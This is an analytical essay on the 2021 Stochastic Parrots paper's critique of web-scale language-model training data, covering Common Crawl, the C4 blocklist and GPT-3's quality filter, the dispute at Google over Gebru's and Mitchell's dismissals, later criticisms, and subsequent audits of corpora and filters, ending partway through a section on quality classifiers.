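# The Stochastic Parrots paper's critique of web-scale training data

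## What the 2021 paper argued about web-scale training data

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, examines the risks of building ever larger language models. The paper appeared at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability, after a dispute at Google in which Gebru and a co-author, Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs. Its fourth section argues that text collected in bulk from the web overrepresents the views of socially dominant groups, and that the resulting datasets are too large to document afterwards.

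A language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to fill a given place in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it makes these predictions over an enormous body of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the model after each batch to improve later predictions. The model learns grammar and facts this way, but it also learns associations, such as which nationalities tend to appear near words for crime. Nobody marks which sentences are true or fair, so what the model learns depends heavily on who wrote them.

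Much of that writing comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. It releases a new snapshot every month, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains. The archive now holds more than 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but none that require a login, so it leaves out a lot of social media.

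*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the training data for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that was the best-known large language model when Bender and Gebru wrote. The researchers started with 41 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019 and filtered them from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The filtered text made up 60% of the training mix. Pages linked from Reddit made up 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%.

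Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from a single web snapshot from April 2019. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, found that most of the extracted text was gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates, so they wrote simple rules to remove it. They kept only lines that end in punctuation. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. They also dropped any page containing a word on a public blocklist of "bad" words. About 750 gigabytes remained. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, later counted 1.1 billion English pages before the other rules were applied and 365 million after.

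### Four stages between a population and a corpus

Bender and colleagues argue that the size of a web dataset does not guarantee its diversity, so even a very large sample may not reflect how people in general see the world. A model learns from a piece of writing only if its author is online, the author stays on sites that tolerate harassment, a crawler reaches the page, and a filter keeps it. At each of these four stages, they claim, "current practice privileges the hegemonic viewpoint", meaning the outlook of dominant groups, treated as if it were everyone's.

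The logic is sound as far as it goes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a group makes up half of a population, and at each of the four stages its words get through at 80% of the rate of everyone else's. Its final relative rate is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so it ends up with about 29% of the text instead of 50%. Collecting ten times as many pages would not change that share, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. The effects compound like this only if all four stages disadvantage the same group, and only data from actual corpora can show whether they do.

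In slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) describes the 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues as a survey and position paper with "No new data analysis or experiments". Its critique of web-scale training data therefore rests on other people's findings and on the reasoning that connects them.

Bender and colleagues argue that internet access skews towards younger people and richer countries. They then look at two sites that matter a good deal to language models, Wikipedia and Reddit. They cite surveys in which women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia editors, and a Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29.

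Unlike the Wikipedia figure, the Reddit figure doesn't describe the people who wrote the text. OpenAI built WebText, the training set of GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, by collecting pages that Reddit users linked to, and those users mostly had not written them. If a 22-year-old man posts a newspaper article, a journalist still wrote it. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016) reports that only 4% of American adults used Reddit, so a small and unusual slice of the public was choosing the pages. But none of the works in this chain of citations shows how those users' tastes affected the views in the pages they chose.

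Reddit users' taste may have influenced GPT-3's training data more than the Reddit percentages suggest. Pages linked from Reddit made up 22% of the training mix, and they also served as examples of good text for the filter that selected the Common Crawl pages, which made up another 60%. The Reddit survey has no bearing on C4, because Raffel and colleagues used neither Reddit links nor a filter trained on them.

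Sites that look open to everyone can still drive some people away. As evidence, Bender and colleagues cite Leslie Kay Jones, who used digital ethnography to document several cases in which Twitter suspended the accounts of people who received death threats while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. Jones lists those who experience harassment there: domestic abuse victims, sex workers, trans and queer people, immigrants, medical patients, and neurodivergent and disabled people. Bender and colleagues see a feedback loop in which people who feel safe keep posting and shape the site to suit themselves, which makes it less welcoming to the rest, who post less.

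The mechanism is plausible, and it is probably the paper's best support for the idea that hostile views are overrepresented. But Bender and colleagues cite cases without reporting how often Twitter suspended the targets of threats or the people who made them. It is also unclear how much Twitter text reached the corpora in question, because Common Crawl leaves out so much social media.

People who feel unwelcome on the big sites may set up their own, and Bender and colleagues reason that a crawler is less likely to find these communities than blogs with more links in and out. Their example is older adults in the US and Britain who blog about ageism. Amanda Lazar and colleagues studied these bloggers in 2017 and found that they worked out ways to talk back to age discrimination, both individually and together.

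*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* did not check whether Common Crawl included blogs, and this is the least supported of the four stages in its argument. The reasoning holds for poorly linked sites of any kind, but not for blogs as such, which Bender's slides give as the example of sites that scraping misses. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* lists blogspot.com among the most frequent domains in the archive as of December 2025.

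The argument in "Stochastic Parrots" is most concrete on filtering, where there were documented procedures to examine. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and a set of books from raw Common Crawl. The classifier scores each page, and the page stays if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with α = 9 is greater than 1 minus its score. In the software they used, a page with score s has a (2 − s)⁻⁹ probability of staying. That is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5, and about one in 500 for 0. Some pages unlike the reference texts therefore get in, but a page's chance of staying depends mainly on how closely it resembles what Reddit users link to, what Wikipedia's editors write, or what is in the books.

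Brown and colleagues checked that filtering with the classifier improved the model's predictions on other text, but this check did not show whose pages were removed. Bender and colleagues object that what the classifier removed besides junk was "unmeasured (and thus unknown)".

C4's blocklist has about 400 entries, mostly words to do with sex, along with a handful of racial slurs and terms linked to white supremacy, such as "swastika" and "white power". Bender and colleagues, crediting William Agnew, give the example of "twink", a slang word for a slim, young-looking gay man. A single use of the word removes the whole page, whatever the page is about. They concede that the list may well keep out pornography and some hate speech, but argue that it will also reduce the text from online spaces LGBTQ people built for themselves, including text in which people reclaim slurs or describe their own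 identities in a good light. According to Dodge and colleagues, who later measured the damage, the list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A mistaken match there removes one suggestion instead of a whole page.

To remedy all four stages, Bender and colleagues propose choosing what goes into a dataset and seeking out communities that the web underrepresents, instead of taking everything and trying to filter it later. They cite movements to decolonise education, which turned to oral history because colonial views dominate the written record.

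### From privileged writers to extreme views

Bender and colleagues conclude from this chain that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are overrepresented in US and British English training data, to the point of "exceeding their prevalence in the general population". They don't give the share of such views in a corpus or in the population, and both figures are needed to establish the claim.

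The participation figures describe users' demographics, which don't establish their opinions. When Pew Research Center asked about politics, 47% of those who got news on Reddit called themselves liberal, compared with 24% of all American adults, and only 13% called themselves conservative. This points away from the far right, so the survey is poor evidence for white supremacism, though it doesn't rule out a good deal of misogyny on the site or among the pages its users liked.

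The argument also slides from dominant views to extreme ones. The paper uses "hegemonic" for viewpoints that pass for common sense. Casual ageism fits that description well, much better than open white supremacism does, and the C4 blocklist removes some of the pages that express open white supremacism. So, at least for this kind of text, the steps in the chain do not all disadvantage the same views.

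"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes closest to corpus evidence a little later, when it cites a study of GPT-2's training data by Samuel Gehman and colleagues, who found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. These counts show that objectionable material got in, but they don't compare the data with what the public believes. They also come from a corpus assembled through Reddit, so they are weak evidence about C4. The same problem affects the chain as a whole, because its evidence comes from Reddit, Wikipedia, Twitter, one blogging community and two quite different filters, and no single corpus passed through every step.

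Two sections later, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes the point more mildly, saying that people in positions of privilege with respect to a society's racism, misogyny or ableism "tend to be overrepresented in training data". The cited figures partly support this version, most clearly for sex and country. This milder claim is also enough to support most of the paper's recommendations.

### Value-lock

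Even a corpus that perfectly matched the population when it was collected would become outdated, because social movements work partly by changing the words people use and the stories they tell about events. Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on a fixed body of text will preserve "older, less-inclusive understandings" after society has moved on.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" illustrates how training data can become outdated with a 2017 study of Wikipedia by Marlon Twyman, Brian Keegan and Aaron Shaw. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly. They also wrote and updated articles on earlier cases, linking separate events as part of one history. A model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from before these changes would reflect the older coverage. The newest Common Crawl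 pages in GPT-3's training data dated from 2019.

Retraining the model on fresh text would help, but Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to do it often enough. Newer framings might also get lost in the volume of data. Some movements go unrecorded, and news outlets tend to ignore peaceful protests and report violent ones, so the record is slanted before it reaches the web. Bender and colleagues thought further training on a small, carefully chosen set of recent texts might work if there was a way to test the result. By 2022 Bender was citing an experiment by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison as a partial proof of concept.

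A model by definition cannot learn from text written after its training data ends. How long the lag lasts depends on the price of retraining, and the paper's claim about that was a forecast. The Wikipedia study is also in slight tension with the survey of Wikipedia's editors. A narrow, mostly male group of volunteers changed its coverage quickly when a movement pressed the issue, which suggests that the make-up of a site's contributors does not determine what they will write.

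### Why bias audits cannot be exhaustive

Developers can also test a finished model for bias and fix what they find. Bender and colleagues value such tests. They cite work by Ben Hutchinson and colleagues showing that BERT, an earlier Google model, associates phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Other studies found more bias against people who belong to several marginalised groups at once than the biases against each group would predict. But Bender and colleagues give three reasons why such tests will never find everything.

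The tools used to audit models are themselves unreliable. Auditors usually score a model's output with another program. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, rates sentences as more toxic when they merely mention a marginalised group or certain personal names.

An auditor also has to know in advance which groups to ask about. Most studies begin with categories that American law protects, such as race and gender as Americans understand them. Other societies discriminate on other grounds, and an audit will miss any group that nobody thought to include.

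The last reason is that people disagree about what "safe" means. The #MeToo movement changed many people's idea of acceptable sexual behaviour, and men and women still differ markedly over what counts as sexual harassment online. A program that flags inappropriate messages has to apply some people's standards over others'. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" therefore argues that certifying a model as safe means taking a political position, and that keeping the old definition is also a position.

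These are good reasons to distrust a test that finds no problems with a model, and they help explain why "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls for examining the data as well. But recording whose views a corpus contains also requires categories and measuring tools, and both present the same difficulties. When Dodge and colleagues studied C4, they judged it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine the identity of each page's author, so they estimated the dialect instead.

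### Documentation debt

Finally, Bender and colleagues argue that a team incurs "documentation debt" when its training data is both undocumented and too large to document later. The term borrows from software engineering, where debt is the extra work that results from skipping a task now. Without documentation, nobody can trace a fault in the model to its source or hold anyone responsible for it. For example, OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so outsiders had to infer what it was like from what they knew of GPT-2's.

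"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that projects include documentation in a dataset's budget from the start and "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget". It takes archives as an example, where staff decide what to acquire and put real resources into describing it. The documentation should explain why the data was chosen, how it was collected, what it is for, and who might be harmed if a model trained on it makes mistakes or is misused. Three of the paper's co-authors had already helped devise formats for such records. Bender had worked on data statements, Gebru on datasheets and Mitchell on model cards.

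Limiting a corpus to what its makers can document would require more of developers than anything else in the section. In practice, computing power and the supply of text had limited corpus size. The proposal does not depend on the four-stage chain, because even if a web corpus did mirror the population, its makers could not show this without records.

The rule is hard to apply because the Stochastic Parrots paper does not define "thoroughly". If it includes knowing who wrote each page, hardly any web crawl qualifies at any size, because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, that information often isn't available. If a list of source sites, rough dates and a description of the filters is enough, a small team can document hundreds of millions of pages, so the rule permits most of what it seemed to forbid.

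## The dispute at Google and the first objections, 2020 to 2021

In September 2020 Gebru messaged Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on Twitter to ask whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. She hadn't, so they decided to write about it together. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that Gebru brought in Mitchell, her co-lead on Google's Ethical AI team, and three other team members, while Bender brought in a graduate student. That same month 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, and nobody from Gebru's team was invited.

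The authors had about a month to write the paper, because submissions to FAccT closed on 7 October. They sent the draft for Google's internal review that day and had approval a day later, according to Vice. They also sent it to more than 30 other researchers for comment. In October, Gebru mentioned the draft to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, who replied that it wasn't his area but that he would learn from reading it.

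In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, called Gebru into a video meeting at a few hours' notice. She told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues, and gave her until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia also gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults, which he could read to Gebru but not send her. He read it to her on Thanksgiving, and the next day she sent Kacholia a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper.

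On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she'd had time to make sure her team could cope. She sent the second to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In it she described the order to retract, accused the company of silencing marginalised people, and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results.

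Kacholia answered the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions. She added that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", partly because she thought the message to the list was not how a Google manager should behave.

### Fired or resigned

Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, but she wrote on Twitter, "I hadn't resigned" (quoted in Fabiani, 2020, *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google*). Both sides largely agree that she had said in writing she would leave on a date to be arranged if Google refused her terms. Google refused them, then chose the date itself and cited her conduct. That is close to firing her, although Dean is right that Gebru was the first to raise the idea of leaving.

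Dean and Gebru's supporters also disagree about the review. In an email to staff on 3 December, Dean wrote that Google requires two weeks for reviews, that the authors had given one day, and that they had submitted the paper without waiting for feedback. Gebru's supporters replied with internal data showing that most reviews happen right before a deadline and 41% happen after it. Dean's email also acknowledged that someone had approved the paper for submission. So the authors did go through the process, but faster than the rule allowed, as colleagues often did.

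By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The next day Fortune (2020) reported that a group of Google AI researchers had demanded changes in policy and leadership, and no longer wanted to report to Kacholia. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

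Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her, saying on 20 January 2021 that she had set off a security system, and fired her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential business documents. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both statements could be true. Google's stated reasons for firing Mitchell did not concern the paper's content, though she probably would not have been collecting those notes if Gebru had still been there.

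Bengio left for Apple after 14 years working on AI at Google, and David Baker, a director with 16 years at the company, resigned over the treatment of Gebru. FAccT's organisers dropped Google as a sponsor. Dean eventually apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and NDTV reports that Google promised to grade executives on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff. On 2 December 2021, a year to the day after she left Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to let people do this kind of work without depending on a large technology company.

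### Seven authors, four names

The final copy was due on 22 January 2021, and Google still would not let its employees be named on it, so the published paper lists four authors. Gebru's affiliation is Black in AI, a group she co-founded. Mitchell, whom Google had suspended but not yet fired, appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". This may be a joke about Gebru's six-page reply to Kacholia, titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". According to a note at the end, the paper had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names because of their employer.

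Bender named the other three in her 2022 slides as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Each had worked on a study that the data section relies on. Díaz co-wrote the study of older bloggers, and Hutchinson and Prabhakaran worked on the study of how BERT treats disability. Readers of the published version can't tell that its authors were partly citing their own research.

### What the firings show about corporate research

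Google stopped its employees from putting their names to a paper that its process had approved, and it would not tell them who objected. Other evidence suggests that it wanted more control over this subject. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained in a long internal email that company lawyers had changed a different paper about large language models. He said the changes played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's technology. The company later said that research on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

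The motive is less clear. One employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising, and BERT was already part of Google's search engine. Others suspected a turf war with internal teams that had closer ties to the product groups. Some colleagues found Gebru too confrontational, and managers may have been reacting to that as much as to the paper. Google also did not suppress all criticism of its models. As WIRED pointed out, Google researchers had published the disability study earlier that year, and they apparently kept their jobs.

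The episode is good evidence that a company can block its staff's research on its own products, which outsiders should keep in mind when they read the research it publishes. But a company can have commercial reasons to suppress a paper whether the paper is right or wrong, so the episode isn't evidence that web text overrepresents dominant groups.

### What Google objected to in the paper

The document Bengio read aloud said the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, according to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time. It also claimed that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described, and it suggested no specific edits.

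Dean wrote in his email that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", and gave two examples. He said it left out later work showing that models could be much more energy-efficient, and recent research on reducing bias. Neither example contradicts the paper's claims about whose writing ends up in a web corpus, what the filters remove, or whether anyone can document the result.

Dean was judging the October draft. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) counted 128 references in a draft it obtained from Bender, and the published version has 158, so the final text is only a partial test of his complaint. The draft also made one of the data claims more strongly, stating that "a methodology that relies on datasets too large to document is therefore inherently risky", whereas the published version states only that relying on ever larger datasets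 risks documentation debt.

The complaint about energy is at best half right. The published paper describes several ways to shrink a model and cites tools for tracking energy use, and the draft already mentioned some of this work. But the paper's most striking figure, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, is a 2019 estimate for a procedure that uses an unusually large amount of computation to search automatically for a good model design.

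Dean has a better case on bias. Even the published version of the paper cites many studies that measure bias but says almost nothing about reducing it in a trained model, beyond mentioning further training on carefully chosen text. In December 2020 Bender replied that the field was far from having a reliable way to remove bias. Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, agreed that this was "still work in progress". Their point was fair, but a survey could have described the methods and explained why they fell short.

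The omission matters for the paper's argument about harm, because skewed data would matter much less if developers could easily remove its effects from a model. The data would still be skewed, so Dean's objection does not affect the paper's description of it.

Gaps in a literature review are also an odd reason to block a paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher in Google's Montreal office, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. FAccT's main reviewers had finished assessing the paper before the dispute became public, without knowing who wrote it, and the conference accepted it on 22 December.

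### Lissack on hidden assumptions

Someone leaked the draft on Reddit, and critics outside Google began to respond. One was Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science who had already said publicly that Gebru's departure was appropriate. He insisted that his article, *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), was only about the paper. He thought the paper raised important questions, but he accused Gebru and her co-authors of presenting advocacy as research, hiding their assumptions, and listing harms while disregarding benefits.

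The first charge is weak against the published text, which makes recommendations in its abstract and says "we advocate" near the end. Bender later called it a survey and position paper, and the first page could have said so. Lissack is mostly right about how the paper treats benefits. The published version discusses one case at length, automatic captions for deaf people, and argues that there may be other ways to get them. It also asks researchers to consider whether the benefits of larger models outweigh the risks, but it doesn't try to weigh them itself.

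He lists twelve assumptions that he thinks a reader must share to accept the argument. One is that language use in general reflects white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views. This misstates the paper's claim about the data. Bender and colleagues argue that such views are more common in web corpora than among the public, a comparison that would make little sense if they thought everyone's language reflected those views.

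Two of the other assumptions are more damaging: that choosing texts deliberately can prevent bias, and that some people are wise enough to choose them. Lissack, who had built a search tool around curated material, warned that curation makes a system worse at handling the unexpected and can turn into censorship. Bender and colleagues recommend writing down the reasons for each choice and working with the people a system will affect, but they don't say who should decide when those people disagree. On the other hand, taking text from the web also involves curation, since whoever wrote C4's blocklist was also choosing what to exclude, with much less thought about what the list would remove from a training corpus.

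### Goldberg on data and size

*A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021), posted on 23 January, was much friendlier. Yoav Goldberg, who works on language technology, had read an early draft of the Stochastic Parrots paper, thought the final version much better and agreed with most of it. He mainly objected that the subtitle asks whether language models can be too big, when the problems the paper describes have nothing to do with size. A small model can also learn from bad data, he argued, and people might wrongly conclude that small models are safe.

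Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the training data. Goldberg added the next day that, even on that reading, the paper shows that size isn't enough to make data diverse or good, but not that a dataset can be too large. If someone managed to collect a huge amount of high-quality text, he saw no reason to expect it to be worse than a small amount.

He is right about representation, since adding more pages from the same skewed source doesn't make the skew worse. But he leaves out documentation, which gets harder as a dataset grows because a team with a fixed budget can examine a smaller share of it. A dataset too large for one team to document may therefore be manageable for a team with a bigger budget or better tools.

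Goldberg's second objection was that "Stochastic Parrots" argues for models that reflect the world as its authors think it should be, and presents this as the only reasonable view. He thought a model that reflects its training text, slurs included, was just as legitimate. Historians might want one to study the prejudices of a period, and a model trained on text without slurs couldn't help detect abuse. But his view partly overlaps with the paper's, which objects to C4's blocklist for removing text that reclaims slurs.

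Several readers replied that web text isn't a neutral record of how people use language. Goldberg answered in April that he had never meant it was. Text from Reddit, he said, shows how people write on Reddit, and sometimes that is what a researcher wants. He also conceded that language models probably overrepresent what is common in their training data and underrepresent what is rare. By then he did not dispute that web data is skewed, but he argued that developers could often deal with the skew later, in the application, instead of in the data or the language model.

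That October, another reader, Roman Werpachowski, pointed out that small datasets can leave out minorities. Fairness researchers often use a set of German credit records with only 1,000 entries. About 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, live in Germany, so a random sample of 1,000 residents would include fewer than one on average. Capping the size of a corpus could exclude small groups in the same way, unless its makers deliberately add more writing by those groups, as Bender and colleagues recommend. But someone has to choose which groups to add, and Werpachowski, like Lissack, doubted that the people choosing would be unbiased.

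## What audits since 2021 found in web corpora and their filters

The first critics of the Stochastic Parrots paper mostly argued about its reasoning, because few people could look inside the corpora it described. Google had released scripts for rebuilding C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues published a downloadable copy of the corpus with an audit of its contents. The team was not neutral in the dispute, since it included Mitchell, a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, and William Agnew, whom that paper credits for its example of what the blocklist would remove. But other teams can check the audit's figures because the data is public.

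### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages were hosted and found that 51.3% were in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, since a Nigerian newspaper may well host its site in the US.

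Website owners' descriptions of themselves are a better guide to where sites come from than server locations. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites from 24 Common Crawl snapshots and labelled each site with the country it mentioned most. The labels were 91% accurate on a hand-checked sample. The US and Britain still ranked first and second, but India ranked third. The American skew is therefore real, but counting servers understates the presence of some other countries.

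Some of the skew comes from the way Common Crawl picks pages. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for Mozilla, describes the process from interviews with the organisation's director and its main engineer. In August 2023 Common Crawl had a database of about 25 billion web addresses, and each crawl fetched three to five billion pages. To choose among them, it ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links:

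H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain y to domain x, and the sum runs over all other domains. If three domains link directly to a domain and ten more reach it in two steps, it scores 3 + 10/2 = 8. Common Crawl is more likely to include a domain with a high score and to take more pages from it. Pages that it hasn't fetched recently get extra points, but about half of each crawl still consists of pages from earlier crawls.

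Baack's account of Common Crawl's method supports the paper's guess that crawlers miss poorly linked communities. If the only link to a site is on Facebook, which blocks the crawler, Common Crawl will never find it. But Common Crawl scores whole domains, so an obscure blog on a large blogging platform may benefit from other people's links to that platform, an advantage it would not have at its own address. Baack inferred from the method that marginalised communities are less likely to be included, but did not count the missing sites.

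Common Crawl's staff accept part of this criticism. The engineer said it was "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web, and that with more time and resources he would first improve its coverage of languages and regions. The director defended leaving hate speech in the archive because researchers who study it need it, and said that people who want to change how a language model behaves should do so when they use the data. That policy is reasonable for an archive, but it means that what models learn from the data depends almost entirely on the filters AI developers apply afterwards.

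### Sites that block crawlers

Since 2023, many publishers have opted out of having their sites crawled for training data, which the 2021 paper did not anticipate. They do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers may visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl's crawler follows it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined these files from the million most visited websites. By September 2025, 9.5% of the sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6% disallowed OpenAI's training crawler.

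Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than other news sites do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 3,668 outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for accuracy blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. By political leaning, the share was 58.0% for neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

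To see whether this changes what ends up in a corpus, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted about 15,000 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. OpenAI's crawler was blocked by 18.5% of the sites with a balanced audience, compared with about 7% of those with a strongly partisan audience on either side. The pattern for Common Crawl's crawler was similar. In September 2022 there had been almost no difference between the two groups. Between 2020 and 2025, the partisan sites' share of the text in FineWeb, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

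Blocking could account for most of that rise. Suppose partisan sites start with 27.7% of the text and balanced sites with the rest, and each group then loses text in proportion to its blocking rate. The partisan share becomes (27.7 × 0.93) / (27.7 × 0.93 + 72.3 × 0.815), or about 30%. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the change, and their figures are hard to reconcile, which makes the direction of the change more reliable than its size. In their discussion, they report relative increases of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones from the period before 2023 to the period after, but a rise from 27.7% to 31.0% is a relative increase of only 12%.

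"Partisan" here also describes a site's readers and does not mean the site is extreme. The word pairs most typical of the left-wing group include "student"/"Yale" and "grants"/"NIH" (the main American funder of medical research), so some of these sites probably belong to universities and scientific bodies.

Blocking counteracts the bias towards dominant groups that Bender and colleagues described, because the sites that block crawlers are mostly established publishers with professional editors. Partisan and unreliable sites then make up a larger share of the corpus, so it can become less mainstream without becoming fairer to the people Bender and colleagues were worried about. The change is also slow, because developers can keep using old snapshots. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for its educational value, came from sites that now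 tell Common Crawl not to crawl those pages.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

The blocklist was the easiest part of the 2021 paper's argument to test. Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates a text's American dialect to compare C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed 42% of the documents the program classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English.

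This large disparity explains little of the shortage of African American English in C4. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and African American English makes up 0.07% of the remainder, or roughly 256,000 documents. If 58% of the African American English documents survived the blocklist, there were about 440,000 before it was applied, which is 0.11% of 395 million. Removing the blocklist would therefore raise the share from about 7 documents in 10,000 to about 11.

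Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later counted the documents directly and got nearly the same result, with 447,032 before the blocklist and 280,604 after it. Most of the shortage must come from earlier stages or from the counting program. That program was trained on 60 million tweets, which are usually shorter and less formal than web pages, so it could easily overlook a page with a few features of the dialect among mostly standard sentences.

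The program also labels texts as African American English when they are not. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of the dialect check a sample of the C4 documents. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts the program gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the mislabeled texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the C4 texts that did have such features, the speakers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of these did not look as if a human had written them. Some were from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

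C4 therefore probably contains even less genuine African American English than the reported 0.07%, unless the program misses a lot of it. It is harder to say how much it should contain. Deas and colleagues compare the corpora with US demographics, but many speakers of the dialect write in mainstream English online, so their share of the population is too high a benchmark for the dialect's share of the text.

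The blocklist also removed many documents that weren't pornographic. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, while others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Among the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal, as the Stochastic Parrots paper predicted. But when they read a small sample of the removed documents, they found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were free of sexual or offensive content, and the rest contained the kind of material the list was meant to catch.

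Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 snapshot. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. Because these rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how often the list flags sentences about each group overall. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the reverse pattern, flagging 3.5% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 5.7% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

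Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One was from a review praising a drag queen character modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so 88.5% is probably too high for flagged text in general. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that a word list is a crude way to find harmful writing.

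### Whose writing passes quality filters

Bender and colleagues complained that nobody had measured what GPT-3's quality classifier removed besides junk. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers are a good test because they are all the same kind of writing and information about the places they come from is easy to find.

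Articles from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. In a regression on 968 schools, average scores were about 7 points out of 100 lower in entirely rural counties than in entirely urban ones. Scores rose by 1 point with each doubling of local house prices, and by the same amount with each increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which suggests that the filter does not simply favour privilege.

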